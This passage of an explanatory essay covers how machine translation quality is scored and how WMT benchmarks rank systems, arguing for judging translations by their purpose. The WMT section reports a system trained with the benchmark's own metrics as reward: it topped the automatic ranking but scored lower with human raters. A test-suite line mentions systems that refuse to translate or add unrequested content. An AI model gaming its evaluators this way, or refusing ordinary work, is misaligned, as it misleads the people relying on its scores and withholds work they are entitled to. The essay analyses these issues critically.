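# Judging machine translation by its purpose rather than by general quality scores

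## How translation quality is scored and what fitness for purpose means

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by software, either a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT. People have graded its output since the 1960s, using two ideas of quality. Researchers who build MT systems usually compare the output with the source text, or with a human translation of it, and turn the comparison into a score. Scholars of human translation more often ask whether the text does the job it was needed for, at an acceptable cost and risk. This is called fitness for purpose, and judging it requires knowing who will read the translation and why, information that most MT scores come without.

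### One sentence and its scores

The German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" means "The dog ran outside." Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, used it to train annotators, together with two faulty translations. "The dog walked outside" gets a detail wrong, and "The dog stayed inside" reverses the event. The common scoring methods treat the two roughly like this (the adequacy and fluency ratings are illustrative, and the full stop counts as a word):

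| Method | "The dog walked outside." | "The dog stayed inside." |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU: words shared with the reference | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| BLEU: word pairs shared with the reference | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| COMET: predicted human rating | higher (expected) | lower (expected) |
| Adequacy, 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MQM penalty, 0 is best | 1 | 5 |
| ESA, 0 to 100 | 80 | 20 |

BLEU is an automatic metric, meaning a program that scores translations. It needs a reference translation, a human version of the same text, and counts how much of the output also occurs there:

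BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Neither dog sentence shares three words in a row with "The dog ran outside", so p₃ is zero and both sentences score zero unless the program applies smoothing. Scoring single sentences this way is partly misuse, since BLEU was designed for whole documents.

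The deeper problem is that BLEU treats all non-matching words alike. "The dog dashed out" is a good translation, but it matches the reference on three of five words and one of four word pairs, the same as "The dog stayed inside". Way's *Quality expectations of machine translation* gives a more extreme example. If the reference begins "The President", the sentence "George Bush often takes a holiday in Crawford Texas" keeps its score when "rhododendron" replaces "Bush". A related metric, chrF, compares runs of characters instead of words. This helps with word endings, but it also gives "inside" some credit for the four letters it shares with "outside".

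Researchers built trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX to judge more than spelling, by fitting neural networks to large collections of human ratings. COMET takes the source, the output and the reference, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predicts the rating a person would give. The score depends on the version of the model and can't be calculated by hand, but a good version should rank "dashed out" highest and "stayed inside" lowest. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found that metrics built on pre-trained language representations could match professional judgements better than crowd workers did. However, a predicted rating can reflect only what the raters were asked to judge, and they weren't told what the translation was for.

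A person with a new text to translate has no reference translation to compare the output with. Quality estimation automatically predicts the quality of a translation from the source and the output alone. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran a trained metric, xCOMET-XXL, without references to locate the parts of a translation that contained errors.

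Ordinary users more often try backtranslation, which means translating the output back into their own language to see whether it still looks right. This would expose "The dog stayed inside", but it can also hide an error. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, one system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for typing something in, which may well come back into English as "entered". *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which backtranslation made users more confident in their translations without improving them.

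Human judges scored translations before any of these programs existed. The older practice was to rate adequacy, the amount of meaning that survives, separately from fluency, how grammatical and natural the output sounds regardless of meaning. The two dog sentences are equally fluent. The Workshop (now Conference) on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems every year, started with these two ratings and later moved to a single slider from 0 to 100. Liu, Lo and colleagues object in *Evaluation Briefs* that WMT's recent sliders combine meaning and grammar in one question, which goes against standard advice on questionnaire design.

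Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks for more work. Annotators highlight each error, give it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and mark it as major or minor. A major error may mislead the reader; a minor one is noticeable but does no damage to the meaning. In the version that Freitag and colleagues proposed, the penalty for a segment (usually a sentence or short paragraph) is:

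segment penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment. A segment too garbled to separate into individual errors counts as a "non-translation" and gets the maximum penalty, 25. The penalty for "stayed inside" is 5 if the annotator treats it as one error, and 10 if they count "stayed" and "inside" as two.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. Annotators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then set an overall score themselves. The scoring slider is labeled at four points: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and perfect meaning and grammar at 100. The 80 and 20 in the table are the scores the ESA tutorial prescribes for the two dog sentences. Professional translators annotated the WMT 2024 outputs this way, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reuses their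 annotations to test language models as annotators.

### From segments to a system average

With MQM, the penalties from several annotators are first averaged for each segment. The system's score is then the plain mean over all N segments of the test set:

system score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

MQM scores are averaged across segments, as are ESA scores. A system that makes one minor error in every segment therefore gets an MQM score of 1, the same as a system that makes one major error in every fifth segment and none in the rest.

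Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. Kocmi and colleagues later found that a ratio of 4.8 to 1 best matched the overall scores that annotators gave after marking errors. The weight of 5 is therefore a reasonable summary of how bad a sentence looks to an annotator, but neither test measured how errors affect readers.

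The original MQM standard recommended weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level, which covers errors that do outsized harm in one particular application, because it usually depends on context. This was sensible for a test with no particular application in view, as annotators would only have been guessing. As a result, the most widely used version of MQM deliberately has no separate level for the errors that a hospital or a court would worry about most.

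The average also doesn't mean much by itself. Kocmi and colleagues had a new group of experienced MQM annotators redo part of a WMT evaluation. For the same translations, the new group marked 0.53 errors per segment and the original annotators marked 3.37, giving average penalties of 1.2 and 7.1. Yet the two groups put about 95% of the pairs of systems in the same order. MQM is good at showing which of two systems is better, but its averages can't show whether the better one is good enough, which people who want to use a translation for something usually need to know.

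### Quality as fitness for purpose

In translation studies, skopos theory judges a translation by its purpose (*skopos* in Greek). The German scholar Hans Vermeer put the theory forward in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Nord's *Functionalist approaches*. It treats translating as an action like any other, whose purpose determines the right method. A translation therefore succeeds if it fulfils its function for its readers, and closeness to the original is only one possible aim. Reiß and Vermeer, who set out the theory at book length in 1984, treat translations that must keep the original's function as a special case.

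Nord (2006), in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, gives an example of a translation that is close in wording but fails its purpose. A hotel list from Bremen uses a German proverb about sleeping as well as one has made one's bed, meant as a friendly greeting to visitors. The English version, "As you make your bed so you must lie on it", is a warning and suggests to guests that coming to Bremen was a mistake. An annotator comparing the texts phrase by phrase could easily miss this problem.

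In her other, contrasting example, a Brazilian applying to a German university needs a translated school report. The university wants it to remain a Brazilian report, with the Brazilian marks and an annex explaining them. Replacing the marks with German ones would make the text read more naturally but defeat its purpose.

Translators learn the purpose from a translation brief, the instructions that come with a job. In Nord's account, which Liu and colleagues summarise, a brief typically covers the readers, the time and place of reading, the medium, and the reason for producing the text. An international standard from 2015 lists 22 elements, including style guides and language variants. Liu and colleagues want people who judge MT output to have an equivalent, called an evaluation brief.

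Nord holds that the receiver decides whether a text functions, but in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium* (2018) she concedes that empirical proof of what readers expect from translations is rather hard to find. When nobody has asked the readers, "fit for purpose" tends to mean fit in the opinion of the translator or the evaluator.

People who work on translation disagree about whether quality should depend on purpose. Koby, Fields and colleagues (2014) could not agree on a single definition in *Defining Translation Quality*, so they printed two. Under the narrow definition, a high-quality translation transfers the whole message, including connotation, nuance and style, into correct and culturally appropriate language that in most cases reads like an original. Under the broad one, a quality translation has the "accuracy and fluency required for the audience and purpose"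 and meets whatever else the requester and provider have agreed, taking into account users' needs.

Both dog sentences fail the narrow definition. Whether they pass the broad one depends on the reader. A neighbour looking for a lost dog can use "walked outside" but not "stayed inside". A program that sorts messages by topic can use either. An insurer trying to determine whether the dog bolted into the road may find that "walked", the minor error, changes the outcome of the claim.

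The case for the broad definition rests on jobs where polishing a translation wastes time. Koby and colleagues describe a help desk where MT matches customers' questions to a database of answers, and a human operator steps in when no match turns up. The operator's translation only has to be good enough to find the right entry. Making it read well slows the service down, so a more polished translation is less useful there.

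Defenders of the narrow definition reply that requesters often do not know what they need. Someone who reads only one language may agree to a rough translation without realising how rough raw MT can be, then complain about a text that met every agreed term. These defenders conclude that translators owe their clients a minimum standard whatever the client asks for. The objection is serious, and it is stronger for MT than for human translators because the broad definition relies on the requester and provider negotiating. A person using a free app has nobody to negotiate with and may not know that there was anything to specify.

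### Who uses machine translation, and for what

MT research has long distinguished three uses. Assimilation means getting the gist of a foreign text, for example to follow the news or to decide which documents deserve a proper translation. Dissemination means publishing a translation for other people, as with a public announcement. Communication means live exchange, such as a chat or a conversation. Readers who only want the gist can tolerate a good deal of clumsiness. Publishing demands higher quality, though it often leaves time for an editor to correct the text first. In a conversation, people can ask again when something sounds odd, but Carpuat and colleagues cite studies in which participants had trouble telling whether the machine or the other person had caused a misunderstanding. Way adds that the longer people will go on consulting a translation, the more human correction it deserves.

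Carpuat and colleagues, who come from MT research, translation studies and human-computer interaction, argue for a shift from generic evaluation, which scores translations without reference to any use, to situated evaluation. They argue that the damage an error does depends on where it occurs, and that sometimes only an expert can see it, as when a clinician recognises that a mistranslation puts a patient at risk. General benchmarks may also conceal rare but extreme errors. An evaluation should therefore start from the translation's purpose and audience, and examine its effects on the people involved. They think the best way to do this is often to watch people carry out the actual task using the translation.

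The third part, the effects on people, goes beyond skopos theory's interest in the reader. It includes people whom a tool affects although they never use it, whom designers call indirect stakeholders. Someone who receives a letter that an office has run through MT, for example, may not know that a tool was used. The paper also counts the writers of source texts, and whole language communities whose usage may shift as automated text spreads. It is a survey that also argues for a position, and much of its argument rests on studies of particular settings. It calls for a classification of uses that would balance general-purpose development against the needs of each context, and does not propose abolishing general scores.

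Their figures on users show why the issue is urgent. A 2021 estimate put the number of MT users at more than one billion, 99.97% of whom are not professional translators. In a survey of 2,520 people in British public services, 33% had used MT at work, mostly in health and social care but also in legal, emergency and police services. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

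Way infers from the mass use of MT that people are satisfied with its quality, since otherwise they would stop using it. A survey of 1,200 UK residents partly supports this, as it found high satisfaction where little was at stake. The inference is weaker for people who have no alternative. Carpuat and colleagues cite interviews in which migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States said that MT apps had failed to make them understood, with serious consequences for their daily lives.

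A professional translator can compare the source with the output and catch a reversed meaning. Most other users have to judge by how the output reads, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Studies of trust in MT have found that awkward wording lowers readers' trust more than wrong meaning does. Someone who knows no German has no reason to doubt "The dog stayed inside", because it is flawless English.

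## The annual WMT comparison of translation systems

Someone who can't read Estonian can't choose between Estonian translation systems by looking at their output. They usually rely instead on a generic benchmark, which ranks systems by their scores on a shared test set. WMT has run the leading public one since 2006. In 2025 it tested 60 systems on 30 language pairs, and bilingual annotators rated the output for 16 of them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the campaign from the choice of texts to the final ranking.

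### Choosing texts and systems

The organisers listed medicine, patents and law among the subjects worth testing, but they couldn't test everything. They chose news, social media, speech and fiction, plus dialogues and school exercises for some languages. These cover a range of styles, and annotators can judge them without specialist knowledge. Each domain had roughly 9,000 words per source language.

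The texts had to be recent, because a language model may have been trained on older texts and their translations. The English news articles were opinion pieces from February 2025, and the posts came from the social network Mastodon in March and April. The English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story published online in April. For speech, the organisers cut clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos and gave participants the video with an uncorrected automatic transcript.

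Strong systems translate ordinary text so well that an easy test can't distinguish between them. The organisers therefore used a program that predicts, from the source alone, how well systems will translate a text. They used it to score every paragraph, averaged the scores over each document, and kept the hardest news, speech and social media documents after removing garbled ones by hand. They had too little fiction to select only the hardest documents. Professional agencies also translated the texts, so annotators could rate a human translation alongside the machine ones in 15 of the 16 language pairs.

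Thirty-six teams entered the comparison. The organisers added 24 more systems: 20 language models, a dedicated translation model and three anonymised online services. They gave all the added language models the same instruction and one whole document at a time. Some models could not reliably translate whole documents. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 27% of the material this way, compared with 97% for GPT-4.1, and the organisers had to resend the rest paragraph by paragraph.

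Sixty systems are too many for human raters, so automatic metrics made the first cut. The organisers used five of them for most languages. Two were language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted to give ESA-style scores, which made both of them judges and contestants at this stage. The other three were the trained metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. Each metric's scores went onto a common scale:

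scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

Leaving the bottom quarter of scores out of the divisor prevents one very poor system from shrinking the differences between the others. The organisers averaged the five scaled scores, then rescaled the average so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. They selected the eight best "constrained" systems, meaning those with at most 20 billion parameters and openly released weights, for human evaluation. They then added the best remaining systems until each language pair had about 18. The others kept their automatic rank as their official result.

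### Rating and ranking

Annotators rated about half of the material, where the systems' translations differed most. They were professional translators, linguists and students, or experienced crowd workers, depending on the language. They saw the surrounding document, the video for speech, and a screenshot for social media, but not the system's name. They used ESA for 14 language pairs, with two ratings per segment, and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Multiplying the published times by the number of ratings gives 2.5 to 12 hours of annotation per system, depending on the language.

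The organisers compared every pair of systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide which differences were real. The test ranks the differences between two systems' scores on the same segments by size, then checks whether they favour one system by more than chance would explain. The organisers used a 5% significance level. Each system then gets a range of ranks, which extends up and down from its position and stops before the nearest system that differs significantly from it. Systems whose ranges overlap form a cluster.

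A small gap in average scores can be statistically significant when a larger one isn't. In English to Chinese, a system named Algharb averaged 88.4 and ranked first alone, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry built on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, which averaged 88.2. Shy-hunyuan-MT's larger lead over Claude 4, which averaged 86.9, wasn't significant. In English to Italian, the top four systems were within 0.7 points and shared ranks 1 to 4.

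### The 2025 results

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. It was the top machine system, or tied for top, in 14 of the 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one. Human translations reached the top cluster in only six pairs. The six pairs below illustrate the range of results, and Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first on the automatic metrics in all of them.

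| Language pair | Best machine | Human translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 (Gemini) | 70.5 | 80.2 | 2 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 (Gemini) | 82.8 | 87.2 | 4 to 7 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 (Gemini) | 89.2 | 79.9 | 8 to 12 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 (Gemini) | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 | 3.2 | 11 to 16 |
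| English to Maasai | 9.8 (Gemini) | 9.6 | 4.8 | 6 |

"Human translation" here means one agency's version of a deliberately difficult text. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations don't necessarily go through the checks that a sworn translation or a published novel would, and that the annotators' tastes may have influenced the result. A win over this reference is good evidence that Gemini can compete with ordinary commissioned work, but not that a court could do without a sworn translator.

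The ratings themselves are also open to some doubt. An MT researcher rechecked the Serbian results and found that annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Some systems had written Serbian in Latin letters instead of the requested Cyrillic, and annotators had given such segments scores from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated nine of the translations on 40 documents. Gemini still ranked first, narrowly ahead of the human translation, but Claude 4 fell from 85.9 to 63.2. One person's ratings aren't definitive either, but the rankings seem more reliable at the top of the table than in the middle.

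### Where metrics and people disagree

An automatic metric can rank systems in roughly the right order even when it misjudges individual translations, because many of its errors cancel out over hundreds of segments. The errors don't cancel out when a system has been trained to score well on the metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic ranking in every human-evaluated pair except English to Bhojpuri, but human raters placed it lower in most of them. Its developers had trained it using xCOMET and a language-model judge as the reward, and both are closely related to the metrics in the automatic ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to pick their output. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, and ranked as the best constrained system in ten pairs.

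Egyptian Arabic is the extreme case, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language used across the Arab world, instead of the dialect. Annotators gave these translations scores near zero. Metrics that don't take the target language as an input couldn't detect this error, which probably explains how a system could rank first on the metrics but score 3.2 out of 100 from annotators.

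The evidence for metrics is weaker on single segments. The five metrics in the 2025 ranking often gave conflicting results. For each paragraph, the organisers used each metric to sort the systems' translations into ten bands, from worst to best. In 24% of cases, two metrics put the same translation at least six bands apart.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how well metrics can pick the best of several good translations. They took about 200 source texts each for English to Chinese and English to Russian from the 2025 data, drew eight translations of each, and compared the metrics' order with the human one. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

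tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The best trained metric reached 5.2% for Chinese and 8.6% for Russian. Ignoring ties, a score of 5.2% means that the metric agreed with the raters on about 53 of every 100 pairs and disagreed on 47. Metrics identified the best of the eight translations 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Language models did better when asked to choose between two translations, and the strongest reached 23% for Chinese and 31% for Russian.

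Wu and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics "completely fail" at this job. That is a little harsh, because the human ratings are noisy. On texts that all annotators rated, the correlation between two annotators averaged only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, and no metric can closely match raters who disagree this much. Still, the language models were measured against the same ratings, so the metrics did miss something that people had noticed.

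The organisers' own comparison of metrics had a different result. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, but metrics with a reference translation did better on single segments. The models tested were older and had to score each translation separately. Choosing between two translations is probably easier.

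By 2026 language models had taken the lead on both counts. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces the official figures for eight translation directions:

| Evaluator | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 0.426 | 0.724 |

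The segment figure is the correlation between how far apart the metric places two translations of the same text and how far apart people place them. The system figure, soft pairwise accuracy, measures whether the metric scores the same system higher as the raters do, and with similar confidence, for each pair of systems. The two columns use different measures, so figures can only be compared within a column. chrF, which only compares spelling, beat all the trained metrics at ranking whole systems. An evaluator built on Llama 3.3 does worse than chrF in the Hunyuan team's own table, although the team writes that all evaluators built on language models clearly outperform conventional metrics.

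The same team used language-model judges to score many current models on the WMT 2026 texts, leaving out three of the 23 language pairs. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6 and Qwen3.8-Max second with 91.3, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 89.5. The two judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and an older Qwen model. A third judge, from OpenAI, also put DeepSeek and Qwen in front, so favouritism can't fully explain the result. But after what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT, an automatic ranking justifies little more than trying these systems.

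### The case for a common test

The human ratings are WMT's main strength. A vendor's own metric scores would have shown Shy-hunyuan-MT as the best system for Egyptian Arabic, but people who read its output found it nearly useless for the purpose. Hiding the systems' names also matters, because several organisers work for companies that have systems in the test. Staff of the AI company Cohere rated all the Italian translations, including those by Cohere's Command A, and placed four other systems above Command A.

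A shared test also saves a lot of work. In English to Estonian, rating 18 systems and a human translation took about 180 hours, and nobody would do that to choose a tool for one clinic or law office. A clinic that starts from the ranking can take the three best systems and test them on its own letters and with its own patients. Starting from the bottom of the ranking would be hard to justify. In English to Icelandic, the best system that people rated scored 67 points above the worst, and no plausible reader would be better served by the worst one.

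Every system at WMT translates the same texts, which makes the differences between systems easier to trust. If two hospitals test two products on different letters, they can't tell whether the products or the letters made the difference. Each WMT system gets around 400 ratings in most languages, and the statistical test compares systems segment by segment. The organisers publish all the texts, translations and ratings, so others can check the results or use the data for new questions, as Wu and colleagues did.

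Comparing WMT results from different years gives only limited evidence of progress. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations reached the top cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. In 2025 they did so in 6 of 15. The lower share is consistent with machines catching up, but the languages also changed between the two years, as did the difficulty of the texts, which makes the work harder for human translators too. The organisers also changed how they compute rank ranges. A fair measure of progress would need the same raters to judge old and new systems on the same texts.

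### What the ranking leaves out

Gemini's 14 first places include Maasai, where it averaged 9.8 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues call translation into Maasai largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. The human translation scored no better and the annotators rarely agreed with each other, so it isn't clear that the score measured quality. A rank of 1 here means only that the other systems did worse, so a health worker in Kenya who started using Gemini because it ranked first would have badly misread the table.

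In the Egyptian Arabic results, whether Standard Arabic counts as a failure depends on the reader and the kind of text. Many Egyptians read Standard Arabic every day in newspapers and official letters, and it would normally be the right choice for a government notice. It could be quite wrong for a chat between friends or a leaflet for people with little schooling. WMT asked for the dialect, so the annotators were right to mark the systems down, but the 3.2 score doesn't measure the share of Egyptians who could understand the text.

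Fiction got the highest scores of all the domains, which surprised the organisers. One reason for the high scores is that they hadn't selected the fiction for difficulty. They also suggest that annotators who look for errors may give a high score to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice and isn't much fun to read. The researcher who checked the Serbian results tried to correct for this by also marking exceptionally idiomatic passages. GemTrans, which ranked in the middle of the table, had the largest share of these, at 5.7% of its words compared with 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made many grammatical errors. A publisher with a good copy editor might prefer such a system to a more correct but duller one, but couldn't identify it from the official score.

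Averages across domains hide differences that matter to users. In English to Russian translation, Gemini scored 94.8 for fiction and 77.0 for speech. For someone who needs subtitles, the relevant figure is the speech score, which Kocmi and colleagues publish, rather than the overall score. Averaging across languages is even riskier. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that they give higher scores to some languages than to others for equally good translations. A metric's average over twenty languages therefore partly reflects which languages are included.

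The largest omission is specialised fields, which the organisers left out so that ordinary annotators could do the rating. That is sensible, but it means the ranking contains no direct evidence about the fields where a wrong translation does the most damage. Even if they were included, a sample of this size would probably miss an error that occurs once in several thousand segments.

### Instructions and side-by-side rating in 2026

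Some of the changes for 2026 respond to the previous year's problems. WMT (2026) announced a task with 23 language pairs, including pairs with Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin, and no preliminary automatic ranking. Human raters would judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones and perhaps, if there were too many submissions, the weakest large systems. To make this affordable, the organisers planned to sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in, so that most of the effort would go into distinguishing the good ones. The findings, presented in Budapest in October 2026, are subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

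*Contrastive ESA* (2026) sets out the new "contrastive" way of rating, in which annotators judge several translations of the same text at once instead of separately. This makes sense because annotators differ widely in strictness. When the Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, the scores for one translation had a standard deviation of almost 16 points on average. A strict and a lenient annotator can at least agree on the order of translations when they see them side by side.

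However, the scores also become even more relative. A translation that looks good next to three bad ones may still be unfit to send to anyone. WMT also gave up part of its independent basis for comparison in 2026. Many language pairs have no reference translation, and according to WMT, the existing references are machine output that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. This will make it harder to compare machines with a human translator working from scratch.

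The bigger step towards purpose is that every sample comes with instructions. WMT named four kinds:

- a formal or informal voice, which may go against the style of the source, for example when a slangy post has to become formal
- a glossary with terms to use
- a file format such as JSON or HTML, which has to remain valid after translation
- an emotional or informal style that the translation should reproduce, such as "yuhuuuuuu" or "WHAT?!?!"

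Ignoring the instructions counts as a translation error, so annotators no longer have to guess at some questions. In a 2025 test of Reddit posts, it wasn't clear whether a system should translate words like "mooooorreeee" with the normal word for "more", stretch the foreign word in the same way, or copy the original. The metric sometimes rewarded copying. If the user asks to keep the style, annotators know which choice is correct.

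Instructions about file formats come closest to the purpose itself. The Hunyuan team, who also translate video games, note that a single broken tag can break the game. A program has to read the translated file, so it is easy to check whether the translation works. Teams took the new requirement seriously. Wu and colleagues, for example, gave the instructions to both their translation model and their judge, which had to consider how faithfully each candidate followed them.

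The instructions are less useful when the translation is for human readers. A translation brief in Nord's sense describes the readers and their situation, and the translator works out from it what the text should be like. The WMT instructions state requirements that someone has already chosen, such as formality, and the annotator checks whether the translation meets them. A formal translation therefore gets full marks even if the formality puts its readers off. ESA also has only two levels of severity, so ignoring a request for a polite form and reversing the meaning of a warning can both count as "major" errors. The 2026 test is much more useful than earlier ones to users who know exactly what they want, but it offers little to those who only know who the text is for.

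### Test suites

Test suites are smaller tests that outside researchers add to the main one. The researchers supply source texts, WMT has every system translate them, and the researchers evaluate the output in their own way. In 2025, WMT invited researchers to "help us break LLMs", and six groups took part with about 72,000 segments. One group used 1,000 product reviews written in the first person to see whether systems made the writer a man or a woman in Russian and Serbian, where the grammar often forces a choice. Most systems made the writer a man more often. Seven systems per language were balanced overall, but only because a bias towards men for some products offset a bias towards women for others. Other groups tested sports vocabulary in Icelandic, legal Hindi and difficult Russian grammar.

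The 2026 test suites focused more on particular uses. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight, including suites on Korean games, legal terms in the different varieties of German, job titles and gender in Turkish, and systems that refuse to translate or add things that aren't in the source. WMT also let each suite's creators write their own prompt and choose language directions outside the main task. A group with expertise in a field can therefore test what the general annotators can't judge, under the same conditions for all systems and without collecting the translations itself. The suites are probably WMT's best answer to the criticism that it ignores purpose.

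The test suites have two weaknesses. They use different methods, and not all of them involve people. The legal Hindi suite, for example, ranked systems with six automatic metrics, including BLEU and COMET, although one would want a lawyer's opinion on legal translations. The suites' results also don't count towards the main ranking, where most users will look first.

The Icelandic results from 2025 show how much a system's general ranking can differ from its performance on a specific task. Iceland adopts many European Union rules through the European Economic Area (EEA), and one suite tested whether systems used the established Icelandic terms for them. ONLINE-G, an anonymous online service, did best. GPT-4.1, which tied for second among the machines in the general English to Icelandic ranking, came tenth. On the Reddit posts ONLINE-G was 31st, and its automatic scores were too low for it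 to be included in the human evaluation. The suite has only about 300 sentences, so the exact order may not hold up. But an Icelandic ministry that relied on the general ranking would have missed the system that did best on the terms it uses. Under the 2026 rules ONLINE-G would have had a better chance of a human rating, but its accuracy on EEA terms would still not have helped it in the main ranking unless the news and social media posts happened to contain them.

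## One deleted character and the errors an average hides

Carpuat and colleagues warn that general benchmarks may conceal rare but extreme errors. Their warning draws on an experiment with systems older than today's language models. In *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) removed single letters from sentences that a system had translated well, then had the system translate them again. The new translations were usually a little worse. But when they deleted the first letter of "Maternal breastfeeding", the system produced a Chinese phrase about raising money for United Nations peacekeeping.

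### Deleting one letter at a time

The researchers trained four systems on UN documents, two from English to Chinese and two from Chinese to English. In each direction, one system learned from 1 million sentence pairs and the other from 10 million. All four processed text character by character, while many systems use longer word fragments. The experiment went as follows:

1. Translate 2,000 test sentences and keep those with a BLEU score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.
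2. Delete one character from a kept sentence and translate it again. Do this for every character in every kept sentence, then repeat the exercise with whole words.
3. Flag every new translation that scores below 0.1.
4. Read the flagged translations and sort them by hand.

Most of the flagged English-to-Chinese translations got only the damaged word wrong, as when "Occupational heath" became "occupational ethics". The researchers didn't count these as severe, but they did count translations that copied the English, left out a large part of the text, or had nothing to do with the source. For example, "esidential institutions: services for children" became just "services for children".

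| System | BLEU on the intact test | Severe errors, one character deleted | Severe errors, one word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 1 million | 0.32 | 18 of 14,722 (0.12%) | 8 of 2,521 (0.32%) |
| English to Chinese, 10 million | 0.40 | 33 of 30,079 (0.11%) | 9 of 4,945 (0.18%) |
| Chinese to English, 1 million | 0.39 | 6 of 11,093 (0.05%) | 8 of 6,666 (0.12%) |
| Chinese to English, 10 million | 0.42 | 1 of 14,031 (0.007%) | 10 of 8,461 (0.12%) |

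Ten times as much training data greatly improved English-to-Chinese translation, from 0.32 to 0.40, but severe errors after a missing letter remained about as common as before. The type of error did change, and all 33 of the larger system's errors were copied English. The researchers traced this to the training data, where Chinese translators had often left foreign names in English. When they removed such sentences from the smaller system's training data, the copying stopped and only five severe errors remained. Test BLEU hardly changed, so someone looking only at that score would have missed the improvement.

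We can't infer much about translation today from these rates. The typos were artificial and the systems are long out of date. The English sentences that were kept averaged only 42 to 59 characters, so many were probably headings, which give a system little context for guessing the missing letter. The counts are also small. Even if the 18 errors were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.19%. They may not be independent, because several deletions in the same name can cause the same failure. The search for sharp drops in BLEU would also have missed a translation that was correct except for a missing "not".

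The experiment shows that the average score and the rate of severe errors can change almost independently. It doesn't show that a high average is a bad sign, because the larger system never had a higher rate of severe errors than the smaller one, although the difference was sometimes negligible.

### What a severe error does to an average

Suppose an evaluator gave all 18 severe errors of the smaller English-to-Chinese system a score of zero. The translations of the damaged sentences averaged 0.66, so each error would cost about that much:

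change in the average = 18 × 0.66 / 14,722 ≈ 0.0008

The extra training data raised the test score by 0.08. No one comparing the two systems would notice the 0.0008 difference, which is a hundredth of that gain.

MQM has the same problem. It gives a major error a weight of 5 and a minor error a weight of 1, so six awkward word choices outweigh one reversed instruction. Suppose a system translates 10,000 segments and its only mistake is telling a patient to take a medicine that the doctor has told them to avoid. Its average penalty is 0.0005. A system that makes six minor errors in the same segments gets 0.0006, so it ranks below the one that made the dangerous error.

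Restoring the original standard's critical level, with its weight of 100, would help in this example, but not with real output. A hundred minor errors in 10,000 segments would still count as much as one critical error, and even the more lenient annotators in Kocmi and colleagues' comparison marked an error in every second segment.

A much larger weight can make the ranking depend mainly on luck. If a critical error carried a penalty of 10,000 points, a system that made one in every 10,000 segments would average one extra point per segment over the long run. But most tests of 2,000 segments would contain no such error and add nothing to the system's average penalty, while a test that contained one would add 5 points. Averaging can still work, because the harm to expect from a system is also an average, but the evaluator needs weights that reflect the harm and a sample large enough to contain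 the errors.

### Errors that never enter the test

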